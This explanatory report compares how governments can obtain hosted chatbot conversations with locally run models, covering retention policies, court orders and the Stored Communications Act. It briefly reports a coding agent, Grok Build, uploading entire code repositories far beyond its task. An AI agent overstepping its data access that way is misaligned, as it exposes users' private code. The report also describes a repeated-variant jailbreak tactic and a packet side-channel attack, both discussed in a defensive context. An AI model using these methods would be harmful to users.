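# Government access to AI chatbot conversations: hosted services compared with locally run models

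## How a chatbot conversation becomes a record a government can seek

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It relies on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text. Most people use a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, so every question and answer passes through those servers. The most popular service is ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, as Tronco reported in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (2026).

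Many of those users confide in the software. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers in which 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. The resulting conversation is a business record with no special legal standing, and investigators can seek it from the company much as they have long sought emails and phone records. How much they get depends on what the company collected and kept, and on whether it can link the data to a particular user, as Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in a discussion summarised in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026).

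Suppose a reporter receives a document leaked from a government agency. She logs in to her personal ChatGPT account, uploads the file, and asks the model to explain the abbreviations, pick out claims that public records could confirm, and suggest which office wrote it. She also mentions that the document came from someone she met in March. Her message and the attached file make up her prompt, which the agency would want to see.

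### The path of the prompt

The words are first on the reporter's laptop, where anyone who can unlock it or controls spyware on it can read them. The chatbot's web page is a second weak point. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of web tracking on chatbot sites, notes that the pages where trackers run may contain prompts, answers, account details and chat titles derived from the prompt. If the reporter has connected her mailbox or browser to an AI agent (a model that can act in other programs), the service may also have access to private messages, browsing history and screenshots that she never put into the chat.

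When she presses send, her browser encrypts the prompt with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protocol for secure web traffic. Her internet provider can still see when the laptop exchanges data with OpenAI and roughly how much, but it cannot read the text. But TLS runs only between a user and a server. The server holds the data in decrypted form because the application needs it to function, as Cloudflare's *What is end-to-end encryption (E2EE)?* explains.

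People often confuse encryption in transit with end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use for messages between people. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt the text, so the company that carries it cannot read it. *Communicating With Others*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, explains the difference. A chatbot company, however, receives the message and writes the reply, which makes it one of the "ends", as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) pointed out. Encrypting a prompt in transit therefore doesn't hide it from OpenAI.

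Someone who intercepts an encrypted chatbot conversation can sometimes infer its topic without decrypting it. Chatbots usually send an answer in fragments as the model produces them, and the size and timing of the encrypted packets reflect the fragments inside. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an experiment that used this pattern. The researchers recorded encrypted responses to 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is ever legal, and to 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. For many models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a standard measure of how well a system finds rare cases. The researchers also simulated an observer watching 10,000 conversations, only one of which concerned the target topic. For many models, they projected that such an observer could catch between 5% and 50% of the conversations on that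 topic with no false alarms.

These are projections from a test on one topic, and real traffic is messier. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have deployed countermeasures. OpenAI's adds random text of varying length to each response, which masks the size of the fragments. The technical paper, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), traces the weakness to the way nearly all such services generate and stream text, rather than to one company's bug. An earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues, which Microsoft also describes, could in many cases reconstruct the answer itself.

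The prompt becomes readable text again at the server. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere, so other companies may also hold the prompt. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which tests techniques for removing private details from prompts, counts the AI company and the cloud company that hosts its service as two separate parties that a user should not trust with private text. Under its threat model, the AI company logs requests and may receive a subpoena for them.

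The model keeps no record of an exchange after it produces its answer, but the app built around it does, according to *A view from DC*, a column from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The app saves earlier messages so that the conversation can continue, and it may also extract facts about the user for later chats. A company could build a chatbot that saved nothing, but customers like that less.

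Automated safety filters process the same text. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows monitoring of any user-submitted content to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. A filter may attach a flag or risk score to the conversation, creating a new record about the reporter that she did not write and probably cannot see.

People also read some chats. OpenAI permits authorised staff and contractors to open user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, fix faults, handle legal matters, or improve its models (unless the user has opted out of that last use). *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through, which seems likely with a leaked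 document full of names and job titles. All five services that Christakis compared, including Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and China's DeepSeek, reserve the right to have people read conversations.

After the answer arrives, the whole exchange stays in the reporter's account history. OpenAI encrypts stored content, which protects it if someone steals a disk. But OpenAI holds the keys to the reporter's chats, so encryption does not stop a court order addressed to the company. Some business customers can control their own keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, but the reporter cannot do so with her personal account. She could use "locked chats", introduced in October 2026, to hide a conversation behind a four-digit PIN. This would keep out a colleague who borrows her laptop, but Tronco found that it adds no end-to-end encryption and does not change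 how long OpenAI keeps the chat. On a newsroom's Enterprise account, locked chats also remain in the message logs available through OpenAI's compliance platform, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, so her employer may have access to a copy.

Users cannot see every copy of a conversation. Online services generally back up their databases, and a conversation may also be stored in a safety log or a set of training examples. Deleting a chat removes it from the account view immediately, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* allows up to 30 days for removal from the company's systems, with exceptions. A court can also suspend deletion, as a federal judge did in 2025 when ordering OpenAI to keep consumer chats that the New York Times and other plaintiffs wanted as evidence in a lawsuit.

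### Open weights, local models and unstored chats

"Open", "local" and "zero retention" describe different things, but if the reporter decides that all this is too risky and looks for something more private, she will find them offered almost as synonyms.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters adjusted during training. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* defines an open-weight model as one whose developer makes the weights available for download. Meta's Llama and several DeepSeek models are examples. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models closed, so users have to send their prompts to a server that OpenAI or a partner runs.

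DeepSeek offers a chat service on its own servers and also publishes model weights. A user of the chat service sends every prompt to DeepSeek, while a user who downloads the weights and runs them on a laptop sends it nothing. A rented server falls between these two cases. If the reporter installs an open-weight model on a machine rented from a cloud company, she no longer deals with an AI company, and she decides what the software logs. But the model is still hosted, so her prompt travels to hardware that somebody else owns, and the government can serve its demand on the owner.

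A local model runs on hardware the user controls, so no outside company is involved in the conversation. Christakis writes that this also eliminates training on the chats, human review, sharing with vendors, and any retention beyond what the user keeps. He adds that local models are typically smaller and less capable than hosted ones, and that they require equipment and skill most people lack.

Programs that run models locally can also store conversations. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home. The researchers put unique tags into their prompts and then searched the computer for them. Under the default settings, they recovered the prompts in plain text after the request had finished, from a log on the disk that the user may not know exists. They found no evidence that the program had sent the prompts to an outside AI service.

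Hosted chats, conversely, can go unstored. Under zero data retention, a contractual setting for eligible business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, the company does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. Automated safety systems still process each prompt, and OpenAI still retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to a footnote to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

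| The reporter's choice | Weights | Where the model runs | What remains of her words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT chat | Closed | OpenAI's servers | A saved chat until she deletes it, and copies for a while after |
| Temporary ChatGPT chat | Closed | OpenAI's servers | Possibly a copy, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI model under zero data retention | Closed | OpenAI's servers | Normally nothing at OpenAI; her own software may keep a copy |
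| Downloaded model on a rented server | Open | A cloud company's servers | Whatever her software logs there |
| Downloaded model on her laptop | Open | Her laptop | Whatever her software writes to the disk |

A few services now aim to offer confidential computing, in which the model runs on a company's servers but inside protected memory that the company is not supposed to be able to read.

### What investigators ask for

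Lawyers divide a provider's records into content and non-content data. Content is what the user and the model wrote, plus any uploaded files. Non-content data covers the account, the payment card, the device, the internet address and the times of use. Some records don't fit clearly into either category. Christakis counts stored "memories" and safety flags among the data a chat generates, and a flag reading "possible classified material" would reveal a lot about a conversation without quoting it.

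Non-content data can be revealing by itself. EFF gives the example of a phone company that knows only that someone called a suicide-prevention hotline from the Golden Gate Bridge. The reporter's account records might place her in the source's home town on the evening she uploaded a file, which would help anyone trying to find the source.

In the United States, an investigator's two basic tools are the subpoena and the search warrant. A subpoena is a demand for records that usually requires neither a judge's advance approval nor probable cause. To get a warrant, officers must convince a judge that they have probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what they may search and seize. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute, largely determines which tool investigators need for which data, and it generally makes content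 harder to get than account details.

Demands also differ in how many people they affect. A warrant for the reporter's account is targeted, since the investigators already have a name or an account. Bulk access collects the data of many people, most of them under no suspicion. Police have obtained "reverse" warrants that require a company to search its whole database for anyone who was near a certain place or typed a certain phrase. EFF opposes these warrants, and some courts have begun to reject them. Because the agency in the example has the original document, it could in principle ask OpenAI for every account that had uploaded a particular paragraph from it, and so find the reporter without having heard of her.

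A copyright case shows that companies can produce chats in large numbers, though the recipients were private litigants rather than a government. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers twenty million conversations. Christakis (2026) notes in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that these came from ordinary users.

Whether the agency can find the source through the reporter's use of AI turns on four questions:

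- What does anyone still hold? The answer may include the prompt, the file, the model's reply, a safety flag, or only a login time, and the holder may be OpenAI, a contractor, her newsroom or the reporter herself.
- Who can demand it? Local police, federal prosecutors, intelligence agencies and foreign governments work under different rules, and some of them can forbid the company to tell her.
- Who may hand it over unasked? AI companies refer some alarming conversations to the police on their own initiative, and they decide largely in private which ones.
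- What can the government take without the provider? Officers can seize a laptop, break into it remotely or watch its network traffic. A reporter who uses ChatGPT faces this risk on top of the others, because an unlocked laptop with the app signed in opens her whole history. For one who runs a local model it is the main risk, since the laptop may hold the only copy.

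## Finding out what the provider has kept

Suppose the agency's investigators become interested in the reporter six weeks after she uploaded the leaked document. What OpenAI still holds by then depends on the type of account and chat she used and whether she deleted the chat. The companies publish retention periods for many of these cases, so she can work out much of the answer before anyone serves a demand. But nearly all the periods have exceptions for safety and legal reasons, and a user usually can't tell whether one applies to her.

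### Consumer accounts

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT chat, archived or not, until the user deletes it. Deletion starts the 30-day removal period, but OpenAI can keep a copy that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

Google automatically deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Microsoft also gives a period of 18 months for Copilot, but only for the version of the app that it replaced on August 18, 2026. For the new version, Microsoft explains how to view, export and delete the history but doesn't say how long it keeps it, so the 18-month period may no longer apply.

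Elon Musk's company xAI promised to remove deleted and "private" chats with its chatbot, Grok, within 30 days (xAI, 2025). ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks companies' terms, shows the same rule for deleted chats in xAI's May 2026 privacy policy. Meta has long had no fixed period, and its general privacy policy lets it keep information for as long as necessary to run its products or meet legal obligations.

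Anthropic is unusually specific about how long it keeps chats that its safety systems flag. Its *How long do you store my data?* allows up to two years for the text and up to seven years for the score the systems gave the chat.

| Service | Ordinary chat | After deletion | Temporary chat | Flagged or reviewed chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security requires; no period given |
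| Claude | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (published for business accounts) | Text up to 2 years, score up to 7 |
| Gemini | 18 months by default | Copies that people reviewed stay up to 3 years | 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed it |
| Copilot, older app | 18 months | No period given | No period given | No period given |
| Grok | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if safety requires; no period given |

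Whether a chat is flagged matters more than most of the settings a user can change. If Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged the reporter's question about a leaked document as misuse, Anthropic could keep her chat for two years after she thought she had deleted it, and would keep the score for years longer.

Human review has a similar effect at Google. The company disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps the reviewed copies, along with related details such as language, device type and location, even if the user deletes the originals. Investigators who had only the reporter's name would struggle to find a copy of her chat, but they might find it by searching for a phrase from the leaked document. The text would still include whatever she had written about herself and her source.

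Sending feedback can also extend how long a provider keeps chats. If a Gemini user has turned off the setting that saves her activity, Google keeps her chats for only 72 hours. But if she reports a bad answer, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of her chats along with the report, and it can keep reviewed feedback and the attached conversations for three years. Anthropic keeps data submitted with feedback for five years.

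### Business accounts and developer access

On a work account, the employer usually sets how long conversations are kept. Google lets administrators of its Workspace office software delete Gemini conversations automatically after, for example, three months, 18 months or three years, or keep them indefinitely. Administrators can also decide whether employees may delete individual chats. If a newsroom keeps every conversation for compliance, a future investigator could obtain them too.

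Software companies often use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it prompts. A person using a legal-research or transcription app may be using a model from OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing it. The model's developer and the app's maker can then each keep a copy of the exchange, for different lengths of time.

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include prompts, answers and the results of safety classifiers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same period for its API, and so does *Security*, the current Grok API documentation from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). Microsoft's Azure cloud has applied a 30-day limit to the OpenAI models it hosts.

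What Google keeps, and for how long, depends on how the customer reaches the model. Google keeps all prompts and answers sent through the Gemini API for 55 days, according to its document *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud, which sells access to larger companies, normally logs prompts only when its classifiers detect something suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

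| Service | Kept by default | Main exceptions | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs, up to 30 days | Some features store conversations until the customer deletes them | No prompts or answers, if the feature qualifies |
| Anthropic API | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Older models qualify; the newest do so only for some customers |
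| Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers, 55 days | Developers' own logs are separate | No period given |
| Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | All prompts and answers up to 30 days for "Advanced AI" models | Customers must apply to opt out |
| SpaceXSI API | Requests and responses, 30 days | Uploaded files and stored conversations | Nothing written to disk |

A developer may unintentionally create another copy. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, logging for the developer's own use is on by default for one way of calling Gemini, and for a second way in projects created since October 26, 2026. These logs are separate from the ones Google keeps to detect abuse.

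### How far zero data retention goes

Zero data retention comes closest to leaving a government with nothing to collect. SpaceXSI advises most customers against it, partly because content deleted this way "can never be recovered or produced by SpaceXSI". In legal language, to "produce" a document means to hand it over in response to a demand. Each answer from SpaceXSI's API includes a label showing whether the setting was on, so a developer can check it for every request.

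OpenAI's zero retention setting covers only some features. Conversations or files that a developer stores on OpenAI's servers remain there until somebody deletes them, even with the setting on. A prompt that passes through a connected outside service falls under that service's rules. For some models, encrypted data derived from a prompt can stay on the processing hardware for up to 24 hours.

OpenAI can also withdraw the setting from a particular customer for a particular model after giving written notice. Under one of the replacement arrangements, it keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs that no employee may review "unless required by applicable law", an exception that would cover a court order.

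Safety monitoring made zero retention harder to get during 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, a person might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. This is Anthropic's reason for the 30-day rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models, released in November, but offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for a limited time.

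That offer is an interim step toward a different arrangement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer. OpenAI previewed a similar design in August 2026, in which its staff would see only the category and severity of an alert.

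These systems keep the text from the AI company, but somebody still has to store it. If the reporter's newsroom uses one, the agency can send its demand to the newsroom, which would at least know about the demand and could have its lawyers object. The agency could also go to the cloud company that stores the data, and what that company could hand over would depend on who controls the encryption keys.

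The companies' own pages can leave it unclear where the data is stored. Anthropic says that data retained from customers who use its top models through Google's cloud stays in that cloud, but Google Cloud says that customers must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so an investigator would have reason to ask both companies. Google Cloud also says that customers' own encryption keys do not cover its abuse-monitoring logs.

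### Files, memories and connected agents

Deleting a conversation does not always delete the files uploaded to it. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file to a separate library, and OpenAI warns that the file stays there after the chat is deleted. A file attached to a project stays until someone deletes the file or the project, unless an employer's retention policy removes it sooner. So the reporter could delete the conversation about the leaked document and still have the document in her account.

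Memory features create another record. When personalisation is on, Copilot stores details such as the user's name, interests and goals. Switching personalisation off deletes these memories but not the chats they came from. Gemini can use saved chats to generate what Google calls "personalized insights". ChatGPT's temporary chats don't add to its memory, but OpenAI notes that they can still use existing memories if the user leaves personalisation on. An investigator could find a list of stored facts more convenient than the chats, because the software has already picked out the details about the person.

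If the reporter connects Gmail to ChatGPT and asks it to find a message, the email text it uses becomes part of the stored conversation. OpenAI says that disconnecting Gmail stops future access but leaves those conversations in place. Similarly, deleting an email from Gmail does not delete what Google's Gemini has already saved from it. A demand for her chatbot account can therefore produce text from emails that no longer exist in her mailbox.

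Google's agent Spark can operate a browser and a computer on Google's servers. According to Google, the remote browser holds cookies with the user's login details for websites, and the remote computer saves files that may contain sensitive information from connected apps. Turning off saved activity does not delete the cookies or files; the user has to clear them in Spark's settings. When Gemini works inside the Chrome browser, Google temporarily logs the content of web pages to the user's account but does not show it in the user's activity history.

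Sometimes even the documentation gives a poor idea of what an agent collects. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that a security researcher had found the coding agent Grok Build sending customers' entire code repositories to company-controlled storage. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete everything, but Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify this. SpaceXAI now lets users turn off retention of their code. Until the researcher looked at the traffic, many customers had no reason to think that a government could have found their whole codebase on the company's servers.

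### When a court overrides deletion

The New York Times case, in which a judge suspended OpenAI's deletions, shows how many people a single court order can affect.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. It wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and it worried that OpenAI was losing that evidence by deleting chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase and data that privacy laws would normally require it to erase.

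The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu accounts. OpenAI told consumers that, under the order, their own settings still controlled whether their chats could be used in training to improve ChatGPT.

Two users tried and failed to intervene. Wang rejected one user's request because the user was acting for a company, and a company needs a lawyer to appear in court. The other, Aidan Hunt, argued that the order created a nationwide surveillance programme. Wang answered in June that a private company was holding the data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit, and that the judiciary is not a law-enforcement agency. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, rejected OpenAI's own objection later that month.

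Wang's reply was fair about the order's purpose. But for several months OpenAI had chats that its users believed were gone, and a civil preservation order does not in principle protect such data from a search warrant.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on October 9. OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts that the plaintiffs identified. It now publishes the 30-day rule for deleted chats again, with its exception for legal obligations.

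By then the parties were disputing which chats the plaintiffs' lawyers could read. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but then proposed to run the search itself and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that more than 99.99% were unrelated to the case. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and on December 2 she refused to reconsider.

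Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026. He found that she had weighed users' privacy properly and did not have to choose the least intrusive option. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily sent their messages to the company, while the people in the wiretap case had not known that anyone was recording them.

The chats in the sample predate the preservation order, so promptly deleting a chat would probably have kept it out. De-identification offers less certain protection. Software can remove a name or an email address, but a description of a meeting with a source in March may still identify someone to a reader who knows the office.

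### Preservation requests from the government

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f), part of the Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a provider covered by the statute to preserve the records it already has on a particular account. The agency does not need a judge's approval or probable cause, and the statute does not require anyone to tell the user. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90.

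After making the request, the agency still needs a subpoena, court order or warrant before it can read any of the data it wants. The provider usually copies the account and stores the copy, while the user keeps using the original. The provision covers only what the company has when the request arrives, so it does not require the company to save later chats.

Whether the agency can get a chat therefore depends heavily on timing. If the reporter deletes her chat on a Monday and the agency's request reaches OpenAI that Friday, the company probably still has the text. OpenAI would then have to keep it, and the agency could collect it with a warrant obtained two months later. If the request arrives five weeks after the deletion, the chat should be gone unless one of the exceptions applied. With a temporary Gemini chat, the agency has only three days to act, and zero data retention normally leaves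 no text to preserve.

Courts and scholars disagree about whether such a freeze is a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches and seizures. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court held that preservation requests to Yahoo and Facebook were not seizures, because the user could still reach his accounts and the requests therefore did not meaningfully interfere with his control over his data. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that such requests are seizures, because a company that copies someone's messages on the government's instructions takes away that person's power to delete them. He thinks the government should need a justification when it makes the request, rather than weeks later when it asks to read the copy.

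## Which US legal demand reaches which data

Once a preservation request has secured the reporter's chats, investigators need a legal demand strong enough to obtain the data they want. The rules are in section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act (SCA), titled *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* in the U.S. Code. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover chatbots.

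### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

*Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) divides the data the Act covers into content, basic subscriber information, and all other records about the customer.

A subpoena is enough to obtain basic subscriber information, including the user's name and address, the times and lengths of sessions, the network address assigned to the user's device, and the card or bank account used for payment. The information only has to be relevant to the investigation, and some agencies can issue the subpoena themselves. In August 2026, for example, the chief counsel of the Alabama Attorney General's office issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* to OpenAI in a deceptive-trade-practices investigation.

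For other non-content records, investigators need a judge's order under section 2703(d). They must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes *Carpenter v. United States*, in which police used an order under the Act to get 127 days of a suspect's phone location data. The Supreme Court later held that they had needed a warrant. A 2703(d) order to a chatbot company might obtain device details, a list of the features the reporter used, or the number of messages she sent each day.

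A search warrant reaches stored content and everything the weaker demands can obtain. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section describes contents as "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which covers more than the words themselves. A chat title would probably count as contents, and a safety flag describing the chat's subject might too.

But the Act requires a warrant for content only when a communications provider has held the message in "electronic storage" for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for content held by what the Act calls a remote computing service, investigators can use a subpoena or a 2703(d) order if they notify the customer first. They can delay that notice for up to 90 days at a time if they have reason to believe it would endanger someone or harm the investigation.

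The 180-day limit dates from a time when people downloaded their email and left little on the server. One justification was that people had abandoned any message they left there for months, a theory McCutcheon (2024) considers ill-formed. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose a single warrant requirement for all content. Large technology companies already insist on a warrant for content, following a 2010 appeals court ruling that the Constitution protects stored email.

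| Demand | Who approves it | What investigators must show | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge in advance | Relevance | Basic subscriber information; some content, with notice to the customer |
| 2703(d) order | A judge | Specific facts showing the records are relevant and material | Other non-content records; some content, with notice |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Stored content and all records |
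| Wiretap order | A judge | Probable cause, and that ordinary methods would not work | Content as it is sent |

### Gag orders

Investigators do not have to tell the user about a demand if they use a warrant or want only non-content records. The company can tell the user unless a court forbids it. Under section 2705(b) of the U.S. Code (2018), a judge must forbid it if there is reason to believe that telling anyone about the demand will lead to danger to someone's life or safety, flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, other serious harm to an investigation, or undue delay of a trial. The section does not limit how long the order can last.

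In the reporter's case, the government could argue that she would wipe her laptop or warn her source. A preservation request would preserve OpenAI's copy of the chat, but it would not stop her from doing either.

A gag order also stops the user from objecting before the company hands over the data. Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) summarises the lawyer David Kris's argument that the routine use of these orders leaves customers unable to protect legal interests such as attorney-client privilege. Kris proposes letting a customer name a trusted third party in advance. If a court approved, the provider could notify that person, who could act for the customer without telling her. The reporter might choose her newsroom's lawyer.

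### Live interception

The Wiretap Act governs the collection of messages as they are sent. Federal investigators need an order from a federal district judge, which the Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn calls a "superwarrant" in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (2026). A separate statute covers live collection of non-content data, such as the addresses a device connects to. McCutcheon points out that a message that requires a specialised warrant in transit can be obtained with a subpoena once it has been stored for 180 days.

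Police have little reason to seek a wiretap for an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, because they can get a warrant for the saved copy later. Interception would be more useful against a service with zero data retention, which normally keeps no copy that police could obtain with a later warrant.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The SCA applies to two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service (ECS) lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email company does. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public computer storage or processing. One company can be both. *From Prompt to Production* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) cites *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), in which a federal court treated Facebook and MySpace as ECS providers for unopened messages and RCS providers for opened ones.

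The category affects how well the Act protects a recent chat. The agency needs a warrant for the reporter's six-week-old conversation if OpenAI holds it in electronic storage as an ECS, but the Act allows a subpoena with notice if OpenAI holds it only as an RCS.

A chatbot seems to fit the RCS definition easily, since the user sends text to a company's computers for processing. It can also be described as an ECS, because it lets the user send prompts and receive answers over the internet. Panelists at a 2026 privacy conference agreed that many chatbots are probably both, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, but acknowledged that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated. *Colorado Lawyer* found no reported decision that directly addresses whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

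Pell and Salgado argue that typing to a machine, as the reporter did, can count as communication because Congress defined "electronic communication" as a transfer of data "of any nature" and did not require a second person. In a passage that Pfefferkorn quotes, they argue that Congress knew people would upload data for their own use, either to store it or to have a computer process it. On this reading, a prompt to an AI service would be the content of a communication even if no human received it.

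Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, also argues from cases about websites. Courts have accepted for over 20 years that exchanges of data between a browser and a website's server are electronic communications, even when no person is at the other end. They have disagreed more about which parts count as content, but search queries and information typed into forms have qualified. Pfefferkorn concludes that prompts clearly qualify too, as do the model's answers.

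This argument is persuasive about prompts, but it doesn't show that the company receiving them is a provider under the Act. An airline's website also receives electronic communications from customers, but few people would say the airline is in the business of carrying messages.

Pfefferkorn also examined the papers supporting a federal warrant, sought in Maine, for a ChatGPT user's data. The agent's affidavit cited the SCA as the basis for the court's jurisdiction, including its provisions on content held by an ECS and by an RCS. Pfefferkorn reads this as a sign that the government considers OpenAI covered, although the agent avoided saying which kind of provider it was. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

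She has doubts about her reading, because the agent may have copied the language from a template for email warrants, and a field office in Maine may not have consulted Washington. She thinks the public may as well treat the affidavit as a concession, but it is weak evidence of a settled government position. An agent who was unsure whether the Act applied would still have had good reason to seek a warrant under it, because a warrant is the strongest of the Act's demands and meets its requirements whichever category OpenAI falls into.

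### The case against coverage

On the best contrary reading, OpenAI is more like the recipient of a message than its carrier, because ChatGPT answers the message, whereas Gmail delivers it to somebody else. Section 2702 generally bars providers from disclosing content but makes an exception where an "addressee or intended recipient" consents. If OpenAI is the intended recipient of every prompt, it could give that consent itself, and the bar would protect almost nothing. Pell and Salgado's account of uploading for one's own use suggests that the reporter was instead using OpenAI's computers, as she might use a translation program, and was not writing to OpenAI.

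The definition of "electronic storage" is another obstacle. It covers temporary storage incidental to transmission, and storage by an ECS for backup protection. A chat history that a user keeps for months does not clearly fit either category. However, Pell and Salgado note that two federal appeals courts have treated data kept for the user to access as stored for backup protection.

A more serious problem is that the RCS rules may not protect consumer chats. They protect content that the provider holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services", if the provider is not authorised to access it to provide other services. Because OpenAI can by default train on consumer chats, a court could decide that it holds them partly for its own purposes.

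A California appeals court used similar reasoning about social media in July 2024. Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother, wanted the brother's messages from Snap and Meta for his defence. The companies argued that the SCA barred them from disclosing the messages. The court held that the companies' ability to access and use customers' information "takes them outside the strictures of the Act".

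Pell and Salgado wrote that no other court had held anything like this. They argued that scanning for malware or choosing advertisements is a form of processing, and that nearly everything a company does has a profit motive. Congress expected private companies to offer these services and wanted customers to trust them. Snap and Meta took the case to the California Supreme Court, where EFF and others urged it to reverse the decision.

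Pell and Salgado's broader reading is closer to what Congress intended, and a federal court would not have to follow the California decision. But training a new model on a user's chats is harder to describe as a service to that user than scanning the user's files for viruses. The narrower reading is therefore strongest for a consumer account that allows training, and weaker for a business account whose contract forbids it.

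### If the Act does not apply

If a court accepted the contrary reading, the SCA would no longer require the agency to get a warrant for the reporter's chat. The agency could try an ordinary subpoena, and she would have to rely on the Constitution, state law or OpenAI's willingness to resist.

The SCA's bar on voluntary disclosure would also disappear, so the Act would not stop OpenAI from giving her conversation to the agency without any demand, or selling it to a data broker from whom the agency could buy it. OpenAI's own privacy promises and other laws might still prevent this. California has a separate statute on government access to electronic communications, but the ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued in a brief that the statute would not adequately protect Californians if the appeals court's decision stood.

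The government would also lose some useful powers if chatbot companies were not ECS or RCS providers. Preservation requests under section 2703(f) and gag orders under section 2705(b) apply only to those providers, as does the immunity companies get for complying with a valid demand. Prosecutors who want those powers have a reason to keep treating chatbot companies as covered.

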